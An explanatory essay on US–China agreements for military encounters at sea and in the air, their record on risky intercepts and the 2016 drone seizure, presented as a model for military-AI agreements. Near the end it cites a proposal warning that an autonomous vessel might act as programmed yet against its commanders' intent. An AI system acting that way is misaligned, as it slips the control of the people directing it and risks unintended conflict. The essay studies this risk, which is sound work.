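# US–China agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air as models for reducing military AI risk

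## What did the two militaries agree to do?

Since 1998 the United States and China have made a few arrangements to keep their warships and military aircraft from colliding and to let their officers talk when something goes wrong. The oldest, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, provides for regular talks about safety at sea and in the air. In April 2014 both navies joined in adopting the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a manual of signals and manoeuvres that Pacific navies drew up. That November the two defence ministries signed two memoranda of understanding (MOUs). The Rules of Behavior MOU covers how ships and aircraft should act when they meet, and the Notification MOU covers telling each other about major military policies and activities. Researchers studying the risks of military artificial intelligence (AI) now treat these documents as a model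 for agreements about AI and as a warning that such agreements may deliver little.

Diplomats call arrangements like these confidence-building measures (CBMs). Rival states share information or follow agreed rules of conduct, usually voluntarily, to lower the risk of a conflict that neither intends. CBMs do not settle the underlying dispute.

### The quarrel over surveillance

A country's exclusive economic zone (EEZ) reaches 200 nautical miles from its coast. The coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources there, while other countries keep the freedoms of navigation and overflight. The United States uses those freedoms to send surveillance ships and aircraft close to China, and China wants this surveillance to stop.

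The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) does not settle what foreign militaries may do in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). *Military Activities* (Sun, 2025) notes that the convention omits military security interests, and that coastal states and foreign navies have each since claimed such interests in the zone. China relies on domestic laws that require its consent for foreign intelligence-gathering and military exercises in its EEZ. The National Interest's *MOUs*, an analysis of the two 2014 memoranda, calls this position contrary to international law. By contrast, Mark Valencia, a scholar attached to a Chinese research institute, argued in The Diplomat that dropping sonar buoys or surveying the seabed might count as marine scientific research, which requires the coastal state's consent, and that some electronic probing of coastal defences might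 amount to a threat of force. The United States has never ratified UNCLOS, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

Most of the dangerous encounters between the two forces arose from this disagreement, including the 2001 mid-air collision that killed a Chinese pilot and the August 2014 interception of an American P-8 patrol aircraft. Both incidents gave negotiators a reason to hurry.

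### A Soviet precedent that neither side wanted

The United States and the Soviet Union had set a precedent in 1972 with the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), which they signed after their ships and aircraft had often harassed one another in the 1960s. It required both navies to follow the international collision rules, forbade them to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships in mock attacks, gave them signals for announcing manoeuvres, and had their officers meet every year to review incidents. After Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009) called the MMCA "evidently inadequate" and proposed a similar agreement with China.

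China had long opposed an incidents-at-sea agreement (INCSEA) because, according to a news summary that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command carried after the 2014 signing, Chinese officials thought it implied an adversarial relationship like the one between Washington and Moscow. Some Americans disliked the idea for much the same reason. Pedrozo (2012) quoted an American view that asking for special rules "almost defines the type of relationship", and also argued that an INCSEA would raise the standing of the Chinese navy, which lacked the Soviet navy's global reach. By 2014, according to the same news summary, both governments had accepted that they could not reconcile their readings of the law and could not let an accident derail relations.

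This history seems to have shaped the documents they signed. The 1998 text provides only for talks, and the 2014 texts mostly refer to rules that already applied to everyone. None of them is a bilateral treaty of conduct like the US–Soviet one.

### The 1998 agreement

Defense Secretary William Cohen and Defence Minister Chi Haotian signed the MMCA in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Its text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), has nine short articles. Article II, the important one, creates three kinds of meeting.

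- Annual meetings last two or three days, with the two countries taking turns as host. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes civilian officials and officers with experience at sea. The two sides must agree on the agenda by consensus.
- Working groups of specialists study topics that the annual meeting has chosen, again by consensus, and report back to it.
- Special meetings deal with "specific matters of concern", and take place only if both sides agree to hold one.

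The two governments agreed to keep their delegates' discussions confidential, except for a summary that both approve for release. If they disagree about the agreement, they consult further. Either side can end the agreement with three months' written notice.

None of the MMCA's nine articles governs what a captain does at sea. Communications procedures between ships and the avoidance of accidents appear only as suggested topics for discussion. The MMCA is firmer in form than anything that came later, because it "enters into force", mostly uses "shall", and refers in Article V to an "obligation" to consult. But the obligation is weak, because it depends on available funds and a side that cannot take part only has to notify the other in writing. The provision for special meetings looks even weaker, because a government is most likely to refuse a meeting when it is angry about the incident to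 be discussed.

### CUES and the collision regulations

The rules that bind captains come from the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs). They specify which of two ships must give way, what lights ships show and what their whistle signals mean. Both countries are parties, and the regulations cover warships as well as merchant ships. But they were not written for rival navies watching each other at close quarters, and they do not address aiming a radar at the other side.

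The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of 21 navies, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in Qingdao on 22 April 2014. An unofficial bilingual transcription, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), reproduces its practical provisions. A ship that meets a foreign warship calls it by radio on VHF channel 16 or, failing that, on 2182 kHz. The main frequencies for calling aircraft are 121.5 and 243 MHz. Crews speak English unless they agree otherwise, and identify themselves by nationality and by ship's name, hull number or call sign. If they do not know whom they are calling, they address an "unknown station" and give enough detail, such as its position, course and speed, for the other crew to know that the call is meant for them.

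After that, the two captains may exchange positions and intentions, using a shared vocabulary of short signals so that an order such as a turn to port means the same in both languages. The code leaves this decision to each commander and explicitly does not require them to share information.

CUES also lists things that a prudent commander "might generally avoid":

- simulating an attack by pointing guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar (the radar that guides weapons to a target) at the other ship or aircraft;
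- firing rockets, weapons or other objects towards it, except in distress;
- shining lights into its bridge or cockpit;
- using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment;
- performing aerobatics or mock attacks near ships.

CUES clearly resembles INCSEA, but the Soviet-era text used "shall not" where CUES has "might generally avoid". Navies adopt CUES voluntarily, it has no force under international law by its own terms, and the symposium does not arbitrate disputes about it. Rajagopalan (2014) reported in *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* that officers at the signing described it as no more than a "rules of the road" manual. It does carry some political weight between the United States and China, since Admiral Michelle Howard said, in remarks published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, that the American navy had agreed with the Chinese to use CUES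 whenever their ships met.

CUES has gaps in its coverage. It applies to warships, submarines, naval auxiliaries and naval aircraft, and its definition of aircraft includes unmanned ones. It does not cover coast guards, although Ton (2017) points out in *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft. Ton also finds the geographical scope unclear, which matters in waters where several states claim the same reefs. The code defines an "unplanned encounter" as one in which ships or aircraft meet "casually or unexpectedly". A fighter that takes off to intercept a surveillance plane has not met it casually, so on a strict reading the code may not cover the encounters that worry people most.

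### The Rules of Behavior MOU

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013 and discussed rules for military encounters, and their navies spent most of the next year negotiating a text. Foggo (2023), the retired admiral who represented the American navy, recalled that the talks stalled immediately over whether to use "rules" or "standards" of behaviour in the title. The Chinese negotiator, Rear Admiral Li Ji, broke the deadlock over breakfast by arguing that a decision to go to war belonged to the two presidents, not to men on a ship's bridge or in a cockpit.

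The preamble of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) cites the COLREGs, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the MMCA and CUES. The MOU incorporates CUES by noting that both navies helped develop the code and by drawing on the same principles of seamanship and communication in its own provisions. The National Interest concluded that the MOU created no new rules, so no American crew had to change its procedures. The MOU added a ministerial-level Chinese signature to a bilateral document about existing rules. The same analysis interprets the MOU as applying everywhere at sea, including territorial seas and EEZs, which makes its scope clearer than that of CUES.

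The MOU is voluntary and non-binding. Its rules are "without prejudice to either Side's policy perspective" on military activities in the EEZ, a key reservation that Marc Zlomek, a US Coast Guard captain, quotes in *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*. The MOU therefore covers how crews should meet safely, but not whether one of them should be there. Zlomek also notes that it applies to "military vessels", while CUES applies to "naval ships". China maintained in 2015 that neither instrument covered its coast guard, but in 2018 it moved the service under the Central Military Commission, which commands its armed forces. Zlomek argues that because of this wording, the MOU now fits coast guard ships without amendment. Obama and Xi had promised an equivalent arrangement for coast guards in 2015, but six years later none existed.

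The memorandum has three annexes. One defines terms, and another covers meetings between ships. Foggo summarizes the central duty in the ship annex as keeping a safe distance to avoid the risk of collision. The two sides added the third annex, on meetings between aircraft, later through the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015), which they signed on 15 and 18 September 2015. The National Interest attributed the delay to negotiators running out of time before the November 2014 summit, while Valencia cited reports that China had first insisted on an end to American surveillance off its coast.

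The air annex was more novel than the ship annex because the Chicago Convention, which governs civil aircraft, requires little of military aircraft beyond due regard for the safety of civil flights. Under the annex, as described in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (Glaser, 2015), pilots should identify themselves and announce their manoeuvres in English on the international distress frequencies, without insults or rude gestures. They should not approach at an uncontrolled speed, block the other aircraft's room to manoeuvre, or interfere with take-offs and landings on a ship. The pilot who starts an interception is responsible for keeping a safe separation, and the pilot of the intercepted aircraft should avoid reckless manoeuvres.

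A qualifier limits these commitments. As Valencia quotes it, the parties should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Glaser gives the example of an American bomber crossing China's air defence identification zone to assert freedom of navigation. Its crew would probably not answer a Chinese interceptor's radio call, because answering could undercut the purpose of the flight. The exception therefore tends to apply in politically charged encounters, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The qualifier matters less at sea, where the COLREGs still bind both ships and contain no general exception for a warship's mission. Aircraft have no comparable set of binding rules to fall back on.

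The other feature is that "safe separation" has no number attached. There is a good technical reason. CUES lists the factors that decide what distance is safe for ships:

- visibility
- the density of traffic
- how well both ships can manoeuvre
- wind, sea and current
- the reliability of the engines
- the training of the crew
- how well each captain understands what the other intends

Two ships holding steady courses could need much more room in fog than on a clear day, and two aircraft closing fast need more room than two flying side by side. Glaser calls the flexible standard sensible, but worries that it leaves split-second judgements to Chinese fighter pilots who often lack experience. After an encounter, a radar track could show that a pilot had breached a fixed limit, but under the flexible standard each government can go on asserting that its own pilot kept a safe distance.

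A clause on danger areas is similar. In the passage Valencia quotes, each side should refrain from interfering in a warning area the other has declared, but the same sentence preserves everyone's freedom of navigation and overflight. Valencia concluded that the whole MOU amounts to an unenforceable agreement to disagree. That seems fair on the parts that touch surveillance, but too harsh on the parts about radio calls, closing speeds and lasers, where the two governments did not really disagree. In October 2015, MarineLink more accurately described the US–China protocols as mostly non-binding, subject to exceptions and open to different readings.

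### The Notification MOU and the telephone link

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*, the other 2014 memorandum, concerns defence officials, not crews. Its original annexes are narrower than its title suggests. Annex I covers policy and strategy. Each side may brief the other on new white papers, strategy documents and major speeches, where appropriate before or at publication, and may ask to meet the people who wrote them. Annex II covers invitations to observe exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Colonels or civilian officials of similar rank review the year's notifications at an annual meeting. Everything is voluntary, either side can leave by written notice, and neither annex provides for advance notice of a patrol, a surveillance flight or a missile test. The White House said in 2014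 that it would prioritise a mechanism on ballistic missile launches, but the annex added in 2015 covered telephone calls.

That annex deals with the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), a line between the two defence ministries that rests on a 2008 agreement. The USC US-China Institute has published the text. For an ordinary call, the side that wants to talk gives 48 hours' notice in writing, naming the caller, the person it wants to reach, the reason and a proposed time. This notice period, which commentators often cite as the time it takes to arrange any call, does not apply during a crisis, when either side may request a call without advance notice. The other side then has 24 hours to reply in writing and may refuse. If the official is unavailable, either side can propose someone else. The two sides aim to complete the call within 48 hours of the first request.

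The DTL is a procedure for scheduling a conversation between senior people, not a hotline that someone must answer. It is useful for containing the aftermath of an incident over a day or two. It can't help captains during an encounter, because two ships closing at a combined 30 knots cover a nautical mile in two minutes.

### Two warships on crossing courses

Suppose an American destroyer is steaming north through the South China Sea, 80 nautical miles off the Chinese coast and so inside China's exclusive economic zone. A Chinese frigate heading west approaches from the destroyer's right. The compass bearing between the ships stays constant while the distance shrinks, so both crews can see that they will collide if neither ship turns.

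Before the encounter, few of the agreed rules apply. The Notification MOU does not require the United States to announce its patrol or China to announce the frigate's. Their officers may have discussed the crossing rule at the last MMCA meeting, if both sides put it on the agenda. If the frigate is on its way to a firing exercise, the national authorities broadcast a warning to mariners and airmen under CUES.

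Under the COLREGs, the destroyer must give way because the frigate is on its starboard side. It must do so early and by a clear margin, normally by turning right and passing behind the frigate. The frigate must hold its course and speed so that the destroyer's crew can predict where it will be. If the frigate were on the destroyer's port side, the duties would be reversed. The EEZ does not affect these duties. Under CUES, one ship hails the other on channel 16, both identify themselves, the destroyer can announce its turn, and neither points a fire-control radar at the other. The Rules of Behavior MOU repeats the duty to keep a safe distance.

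Suppose the frigate's captain has orders to push the destroyer out of the area and swings across its bow. This breaks the COLREGs, because the frigate has the right of way and must keep its course and speed. The destroyer must still do whatever will best avoid a collision. The meeting is no longer casual or unexpected, so a lawyer could argue that CUES no longer applies. The MOU still applies, but the captains may have quite different views of what distance is safe.

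Afterwards, either government can raise the episode at the next annual MMCA meeting, the forum the MOU designates for complaints about behaviour, or propose a special meeting, which the other can decline. If the ships collided, a minister can request a DTL call, but may wait up to a day for an answer. None of these arrangements provides a neutral party to judge disputes. The National Interest notes that neither the MOU nor the MMCA has an enforcement mechanism, and that nobody had settled whether one side would tell the other if it disciplined a pilot or captain.

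The instruments perform three functions. *Consultation*, which the MMCA provides, is discussion between officers about past incidents and how to interpret the rules. *Conduct rules* govern how crews act while they are in sight of each other, and come from the COLREGs, CUES and the Rules of Behavior MOU. *Notification* means informing the other government of a policy, an exercise or a crisis, through the Notification MOU and the DTL. A government can quickly halt consultation and notification by declining a meeting or leaving a request unanswered. Conduct rules can keep working without meetings, but they depend on the orders captains and pilots have.

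## Have the agreements prevented dangerous encounters, and did the channels stay open?

The MMCA was three years old when American and Chinese forces had their only known collision. On 1 April 2001, in good flying weather, a Chinese F-8 fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided over the South China Sea. The fighter crashed and its pilot died, while the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, a study for the US Naval War College, found that the MMCA appeared to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. Annual meetings could hardly have stopped two pilots from colliding, but the officers did have a problem to discuss. According to *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, Chinese pilots had begun intercepting American reconnaissance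 flights aggressively in December 2000.

### Encounters before and after the 2014 rules

In March 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable. A Chinese military aircraft flew low over it, and trawlers with civilian crews manoeuvred close to it, apparently under official direction. Griffiths reports the use of grappling hooks, searchlights and fire hoses, but no serious damage. Even if the 2014 rules had existed, they might not have helped, because, as Williams (2021) notes in *What’s Next for U.S.-China Military Relations?*, they do not expressly cover China's maritime militia, an armed reserve force that includes fishing boats.

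The August 2014 interception of an American P-8 patrol aircraft came closer to killing people. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by The National Interest said that a Chinese J-11 fighter crossed under the P-8 three times, once with 50 to 100 feet between them. It then brought its wingtip within 20 feet of the P-8 and rolled over it at a distance of 45 feet. At one point the Chinese pilot turned the fighter's belly towards the P-8 to show its weapons, so he could not see the plane he was passing.

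Three months later the two ministries signed the Rules of Behavior MOU, but dangerous encounters continued. In September 2018 a Chinese warship headed straight at the destroyer USS Decatur, which was sailing within 12 nautical miles of Gaven Reef to challenge China's claims there. The Decatur turned away in time to avoid a collision. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), a study based partly on interviews with American and Chinese experts, puts the closest distance between the ships at 41 metres.

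The MOU may not have applied to this encounter. The National Interest had read it as covering territorial seas, but the experts Crisis Group consulted on both sides said it did not. The two governments also disagree about which waters around the reefs are territorial, and therefore about where their own rules apply. The COLREGs bound both captains whether or not the MOU applied.

American accounts of the next few years describe a run of close passes:

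- In May 2022 a Chinese fighter crossed under the nose of an American aircraft over the East China Sea, so that the crew lost sight of it. The Department of Defense said that it then came back to within 15 feet to the side and 10 feet below.
- In December 2022 a J-11 flew within 20 feet of the nose of an RC-135 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The American pilot had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision.
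- In May 2023 a J-16 fighter cut in front of another RC-135 and forced it to fly through the turbulence in its wake.
- In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer overtook the USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait and crossed its bow at 150 yards.
- In October 2023 a Chinese pilot closed on a B-52 bomber at night. Pacific Air Forces' *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea* called this contrary to international air safety rules.

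The five cases from December 2022 to June 2023 come from the Department of Defense's *Defense Leaders See Increase in Risky Chinese Intercepts* (2023). None ended in a collision, but the aircraft came at least as close as they had in August 2014. Vague wording explains little of this, because the 2015 air annex makes the intercepting pilot responsible for safe separation, and the COLREGs require an overtaking ship to keep clear of the one it is passing. If the American accounts are accurate, the Chinese crews were ignoring some of the clearest rules they had.

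### What the intercept counts show

The Pentagon's early counts were small. Its Pacific Fleet reported 18 "unsafe and/or unprofessional" encounters with Chinese forces between 2016 and late 2018, and officials said at least three of them were interceptions of surveillance planes. An official later counted nine "concerning incidents" between aircraft from March to May 2020 alone.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*, the Pentagon documented more than 180 "coercive and risky" interceptions of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the entire previous decade. It also documented around 100 incidents involving allies. If so, the average annual rate of interceptions of American aircraft rose more than fivefold.

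The labels changed between these counts, so they don't form a single trend. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Admiral John Aquilino, then head of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, said not all of the 180 encounters had been unsafe and unprofessional. Most interceptions are never counted. The commander of Pacific Air Forces told Breaking Defense that Chinese aircraft intercepted American ones as many as ten times a day, and that most of these interceptions were not a concern. Ten a day for two years would be about 7,300 interceptions, of which 180 is 2.5 per cent. At three a day, the share would be about 8 per cent. At either rate, most pilots kept a reasonable distance, but a few per cent is still a lot because one mistake can kill a crew.

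The Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* stated that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had made fewer risky interceptions of American aircraft since late 2023 than in the previous two years, but continued unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces. The department's summary gave no number for the decline, and the comparison does not cover 2025 or 2026.

More military traffic creates more chances for dangerous encounters, but the growth in American flights looks far too small to explain the fivefold rise in incidents during the 2021–23 surge, unless American officials also became much keener to record them. A Beijing think-tank counted nearly 1,000 American reconnaissance sorties over the South China Sea in 2020 and 1,200 in 2021, an increase of about 20 per cent. A Chinese defence spokesman said in April 2021 that American surveillance aircraft had increased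 their activity around China by more than 40 per cent in a year. The Chinese navy also expanded, from 110 ships in 2000 to 360 in 2020.

That last possibility is hard to dismiss because nearly all the numbers come from the United States, whose officials decide what to classify as risky and which videos to release. Admiral Scott Swift, a former Pacific Fleet commander, told Crisis Group that the ambiguity about what is unsafe lets Americans accuse Chinese crews for political reasons, such as looking tough at home. China has also complained about American conduct. In April 2021 a Chinese official said that an American destroyer had "seriously obstructed" a Chinese carrier group and endangered both sides. A neutral body with access to both militaries' radar tracks could settle some of these cases, but neither government has accepted one.

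The hardest problem in judging the agreements is that nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Some experts told Crisis Group that the agreements had helped accustom the PLA to standard international practice, and officials on both sides have called the MOU effective. They may be right, but the absence of another fatal collision is weak evidence for this, since 13 of the years without one passed before the 2014 rules existed.

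The surge in interceptions began in autumn 2021, while the MMCA was still meeting. It faded after late October 2023, according to KTVZ's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*, around the time that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and about five months before the MMCA talks resumed. The rules stayed the same throughout. Such a quick decline without safety talks suggests that pilots were following orders, or at least a signal from above, rather than acting recklessly on their own. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, had already described the interceptions as a "centralized and concerted campaign" to make the United States change its operations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

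### Calls and meetings

For twelve hours after the 2001 collision, most of the American embassy's calls to Chinese officials went unanswered, according to Crisis Group, and the officials who did answer had no information. Neither side used the presidential hotline they had set up in 1998. Both governments made public statements before consulting each other or establishing the facts, which made it harder to compromise in private. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. It released them after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. The United States did not apologise for the collision itself, and neither government insisted on settling who had caused it.

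Crisis Group attributes much of this silence to how China makes decisions. Senior Chinese officers can't decide for themselves to take an American call. A request for a DTL call goes to an office of the Central Military Commission, and whoever answers has nothing to say until the leadership has settled its position. Chinese officials may also believe that calling first means accepting blame.

The DTL has worked during at least one scare. In the autumn of 2020, many people in Beijing believed that President Donald Trump might attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands to help his re-election. American defence officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the DTL to say that no attack was coming. A Chinese defence spokesman then said publicly that the United States had no intention of creating a military crisis. There had been no crash or death, so neither government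 had to defend its account of who was at fault.

A call can cause a misunderstanding even when it goes through. In one unofficial exercise, American and Chinese experts simulated a crisis in which an American reconnaissance plane was shot down during a Chinese live-fire drill. The organisers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. The Chinese players assumed that the Americans already knew, so they did not mention it on the first call. The Americans took this omission to mean that the shooting might have been deliberate.

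The two sides have met under the MMCA nearly every year, but they spent many of those meetings arguing over the agenda. China wanted to discuss American surveillance, while the United States wanted to discuss how to fly and sail safely. In 2005 they created a separate policy dialogue to move the larger dispute out of the MMCA meetings, with little success. A session planned for December 2020 never took place. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command called the PLA a "no-show", while a Chinese analyst told Crisis Group that the Americans had refused every Chinese request about the agenda. The two sides met by video a year later, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) described the MMCA in its readout as "a guardrail for military encounters".

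China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. This closed the main forum for discussing the intercept campaign, which was already under way. According to the Department of Defense, the PLA largely denied, cancelled or ignored American requests for communication during 2023. In October of that year, Aquilino said he had been asking to speak to his Chinese counterparts for two and a half years, so his requests began well before Pelosi's visit.

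Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. MMCA talks resumed in April 2024 after a gap of about 28 months. *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea* (Baldor, 2024) reported that officials met to discuss unsafe and aggressive incidents. That September, the head of Indo-Pacific Command spoke by video with the commander of China's Southern Theater, the kind of call Aquilino had failed to get. The annual MMCA session followed in November in Qingdao. *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks* (Sim) reported that both the Chinese navy and air force took part.

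The two militaries have kept meeting since then. They held another MMCA meeting in 2025 and a working group in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026. A separate working group on crisis communication, which first met in 2020, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the meeting dealt with how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Global Times, 2026).

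The latest MMCA session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reported that the delegates reviewed a year of encounters under the Rules of Behavior MOU, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reported that they agreed on an agenda for 2027. Neither outlet said what the review found. Because the discussions are confidential, outsiders can confirm that the officers met but have little way to tell whether the meetings changed anything.

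### Two explanations

*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the annual China report from the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), concludes that contact comes and goes because China uses military engagements to "punish or reward" the United States, instead of valuing them for keeping the peace.

China's suspensions of military contacts have mostly followed American actions it opposed. It cut contacts after the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010, called off talks between the two joint staffs after American sanctions in 2018, and cancelled meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese scholar quoted by Crisis Group, describes cancelling meetings as a "low-cost but highly indicative policy tool".

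But Washington has also restricted contact. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did so after the 2001 collision. In 2021 the Pentagon insisted on speaking to a more senior Chinese general than the defence minister, which was one reason the two defence chiefs did not talk until April 2022. The reward theory also does not fit well with the events of November 2024, when China refused a meeting with the American defence secretary but still hosted the MMCA talks in Qingdao. Perhaps Beijing has begun to protect the working-level safety talks from political disputes with Washington, though one month is thin evidence. Nor does the theory explain the unanswered calls of 2001 very well if the officials on duty simply had no instructions. Better relations might end a deliberate refusal to talk, but duty officers would still need the authority to speak.

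Chinese officials see the American surveillance itself as the problem. After the December 2021 session, the defence ministry said that the safety of ships and aircraft was "indivisible from national security" and that American military activity and exercises were the root cause of the danger. One Chinese analyst told Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." On this view, safety rules mainly protect American forces, which operate near China all the time, while Chinese forces seldom operate near the United States. A rule that makes close encounters predictable therefore lets the United States continue its surveillance at less risk. By the same logic, some risk is useful to China because it may persuade American commanders to hold back. Williams found that Chinese participants in crisis talks often thought the American aim was to limit China's freedom of manoeuvre.

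This argument is stronger than American officials tend to admit. It correctly predicts where dangerous encounters happen. The EP-3, the Impeccable, the P-8 and the RC-135s were gathering intelligence or patrolling near China, the Decatur was challenging a Chinese claim, and the Chung-Hoon was passing through the Taiwan Strait. It also explains why China would sign the rules and attend the meetings but still comply selectively.

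American surveillance explains much less about how and when the encounters happen. A fighter pilot can shadow a surveillance plane and protest from several hundred feet away, so the American presence does not force anyone to fly within 20 feet of the plane's nose. As far as the patchy figures show, the danger also did not rise and fall with that presence. The Pentagon said in June 2023 that it would keep flying and sailing wherever international law allowed. If it did so at roughly the same rate, American surveillance can't account for the drop in risky interceptions a few months later.

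Crisis Group combines parts of both accounts, arguing that Beijing wants to avoid a crisis but does not want to make American operations near China comfortable. That would explain why Beijing keeps the rules in force and lets its pilots break them when relations are bad. Hu Bo, a Chinese maritime scholar, has written that the rules need a "positive political atmosphere" to work. They had one in November 2026, when Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen while the officers were in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese navy said the Shanghai session was meant to carry out the two leaders' consensus. If the pattern since 2008 holds, another serious dispute over Taiwan could close the MMCA again, and the safety of the next interception would depend heavily on what Beijing had told its pilots.

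## How could encounter rules be extended to uncrewed and autonomous systems?

On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, an unarmed American survey ship, was recovering two underwater drones about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue ship lowered a small boat, and its crew took one of the drones. The whole incident happened within 500 yards, according to Cronk's official Pentagon account, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The Bowditch's crew demanded the drone back by radio, but the Chinese crew ignored them and signed off with "We are returning to normal operations."

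The drone was an ocean glider, which measures salinity, temperature and the speed of sound in seawater. Navies want these data because the properties measured affect how well sonar can find submarines. China handed the glider to an American destroyer on 19 December, near where its sailors had taken it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016) called the seizure unlawful and unprofessional, and promised to raise any further findings through the MMCA. The Americans therefore had a forum for their complaint, but it was much less clear which rule the Chinese crew had broken.

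### A vessel without a crew

China's defence ministry spokesman said that a naval lifeboat had found an "unidentified device" and examined it to protect passing ships, according to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). He then demanded an end to American surveillance. The safety explanation is hard to believe. The Navalist's *Uncharted Waters* (2016) pointed out that the Bowditch was in sight and had radioed the Chinese ship, and the Pentagon said that the drone was clearly marked.

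China also could not easily claim to be policing its own waters. Xinhua said the drone was captured "in its waters", but the site lay outside even the nine-dash line, which China draws around its claims in the South China Sea. *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017), a note in the American Journal of International Law, found no Chinese government statement on the seizure suggesting jurisdiction there.

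The American legal case was that the glider had sovereign immunity, meaning no other state may exercise jurisdiction over it. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, argued that several treaties define "vessel" broadly enough to include a drone, and that a government vessel on non-commercial service is immune with or without people aboard. Valencia disagreed in The Diplomat's *US China underwater drone incident legal grey areas* (2017). The COLREGs define a vessel as a craft that can serve as "a means of transportation on water", and a glider does not carry people. UNCLOS does not settle the matter because it never defines "ship", as Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes.

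Valencia thought the Philippines might have its own complaint about research done without its consent, because a US Navy spokesman had said the drone was collecting "unclassified scientific data".

The American lawyers and Valencia agreed that the glider was not a warship, because UNCLOS says that a warship has a crew under military discipline. This matters more for encounter rules than the immunity question does, because the Rules of Behavior MOU borrows the UNCLOS definition. The MOU also states that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent, according to *Uncrewed but Confident*, a War on the Rocks article by the retired American submarine officer Tom Shugart. The Chinese crew would have broken that provision if the glider had been a military vessel, but on Shugart's reading of the definitions, it probably did not count as one.

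It is also unclear whether the seizure was an unsafe encounter. Kraska and Pedrozo thought it broke the COLREGs, which require mariners to avoid closing on other vessels, but that again depends on whether the glider was a vessel. The duty to keep a safe distance exists to prevent accidents, and the Chinese crew picked up a small drone on purpose without endangering anyone.

Some Chinese officers wanted China to do the same in future cases. Senior Captain Cao Weidong of the Chinese navy's research institute said the case set "operating standards" for similar events, The Navalist reported, and a retired admiral said China would salvage such drones and decrypt their recordings. Neither man was announcing policy. Yan Yan, a legal scholar at a Chinese government think tank, was more accommodating, telling Huang in *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes* that CUES could not apply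 to underwater drones at present but that its members could add an appendix.

The lack of a crew also matters in the air. According to the United States, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, then struck it, and the drone was lost. Russia denied any contact. Shugart argued that these manoeuvres would have violated INCSEA, the US–Soviet agreement that Russia inherited, if the drone had carried a crew.

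### From an idea to a draft

In 2021, before the Black Sea collision, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modeled on INCSEA. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published their proposal in *AI and International Stability*. They worried about malfunctions, but also that an autonomous vessel could work exactly as designed and still do something that no commander on the spot would have wanted. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard guidance that no longer makes sense. An autonomous vessel follows its programming, and its programmers cannot anticipate every situation in a contested sea.

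Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance at all. That claim is outdated, since current language models handle such instructions well. But a navy still can't be sure what a model will do when a foreign frigate cuts across a drone's path.

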